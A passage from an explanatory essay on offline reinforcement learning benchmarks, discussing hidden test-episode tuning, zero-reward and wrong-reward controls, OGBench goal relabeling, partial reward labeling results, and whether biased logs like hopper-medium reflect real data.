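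The paper's main concern is that many researchers tune settings in the real environment and report the best result without counting the test episodes they used. To account for these episodes, Jackson and colleagues train 20 policies for each algorithm and log, with settings drawn at random from a fixed range. They then repeatedly pick eight of these policies and simulate a search for the best one, in which each trial gives the return of a single episode. Finally, they plot the chosen policy's true average score against the number of test episodes.

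On hopper-medium, more testing sometimes led to choosing a worse policy. Some policies had a lower average return than others but a higher return in their best episode, so a few lucky trials made them look better than they were.

The same procedure would make a good wrong-reward control. Researchers could run it once with the true rewards and once with zeros, then compare the two curves. The comparison would show how much the logged rewards help when only, say, 10 test episodes are available, and whether that advantage shrinks as more testing on the real task supplies the missing information.

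Such a control would need to account for the common shortcut of using code from the real environment to decide when a simulated episode ends. Earlier model-based methods did this. Jackson and colleagues did the same for comparability, but they advise against it in future. Even with zero rewards, this code would give the algorithm the exact criteria for which postures count as a fall.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a newer benchmark, largely avoids the problem through its design. It has 85 datasets of robots moving through mazes, robot arms handling objects, and programs drawing pictures. The logs contain no rewards. A policy receives a goal, and its score is the average success rate over five goals that share the same log. The benchmark also has versions for ordinary offline algorithms, which train on a reward for one fixed goal.

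An algorithm that ignored the reward would learn the same policy for all five goals, apart from random variation. If that policy went straight to one goal and stopped there, it would score 20%. It could do better by wandering, since an episode counts as a success as soon as the robot reaches the goal, but in a large maze it would often run out of time. Park and colleagues also aimed to include, for each type of task, at least one on which the best current method succeeds only 20 to 30% of the time, so a better algorithm could score visibly higher.

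Researchers now use these versions to test ordinary offline algorithms. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) runs all its experiments on OGBench, and its standard set alone has 50 tasks, with five goals in each of ten environments. The same transitions get new reward labels for each goal.

In this setup, the labels for one goal serve as wrong rewards for the other four. A researcher can train a policy on one goal's labels and test it on the other goals. If the policy succeeds only on the goal it was trained on, it must have learned that goal from the labels. Any terminal flags that mark success have to change along with the rewards, or they could reveal the goal by themselves.

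Work on learned rewards has gone further in adopting explicit controls, perhaps because the problem is worse there. Choi and colleagues designed their datasets so that training on them with wrong rewards would fail, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports a zero-reward baseline on every task.

### How many reward labels a task needs

A zero-reward control compares training on all the reward labels with training on none, but a task can depend heavily on rewards and still need very few of them. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) tested partial labeling. They took logs without rewards, revealed the rewards for a selected subset of states, filled in the rest with a default value such as zero, and trained a policy with Q-learning.

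The table shows returns on four small tasks. "Best choice" is the most useful set of states of that size, and "best rule" is the most successful of five simple rules for choosing states, such as picking those that occur most often in the log.

| Task | Best choice, 10% of states | Best rule, 10% | Best rule, 50% | Best choice, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 17.1 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 17.7 |
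| TwoRooms | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| CliffWalk | −96 | −392 | −87 | −13 |

In the first three tasks, rewards in a tenth of the states are enough to train a nearly optimal policy, if they are the right states. Finding those states required repeatedly testing trained policies on the true reward, which is impossible with only logged data. With states chosen by the simple rules, about half the states were enough in Graph and Tree, but not in TwoRooms.

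CliffWalk needs far more labels. The program has to walk along a cliff without stepping off, and even when the best half of the states to label is chosen, the return is only about −75. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the most useful labels mark the goal and good routes to it, and that dangerous states need labels early. Unlabelled cliff edges probably explain some of the very low returns on CliffWalk, since they look harmless if their reward is recorded as zero.

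Ordinary Q-learning has no pessimism, so we can't infer from these numbers how many labels ATAC would need. It may need none on a dataset like hopper-medium. But revealing only some of the rewards would still work as a finer control for any offline algorithm. A benchmark could report scores with 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the rewards revealed, and a flat curve would indicate that the rewards hardly matter.

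### Are biased logs realistic?

One defense of benchmarks like hopper-medium is that real logs are biased too. Li and colleagues point out that people often cut failed attempts short and step in before accidents. An algorithm that benefits from such bias on D4RL may also benefit from it in a hospital or factory. Someone who only wants a policy that works has no reason to care whether its quality comes from the rewards or from how the log was collected.

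This is a reasonable defence of keeping biased logs in a benchmark, but it changes what a high score means. The score is then evidence that an algorithm works on logs with a similar bias. It can't also be evidence that the algorithm is good at maximising returns, which is what researchers who propose a new way of estimating values usually want to claim.

The similarity to real logs is also uncertain. Li and colleagues support it with plausible examples, not measurements. In hopper, every recording stops at a fall, but a human supervisor may react late, miss some failures, or stop a good run because a battery is empty. Some real logs could even have the opposite bias, for example if recordings stop at success without a terminal flag.

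A benchmark could test this by varying the bias. Its designers could take one set of hopper recordings that continue after a fall and publish three versions: one that cuts the recordings at every fall, one that cuts them at half of the falls, and one that never cuts them early. An algorithm that scores well only on the first version depends on reliable interventions, and a hospital or factory with less consistent logs would want to know that before using it.
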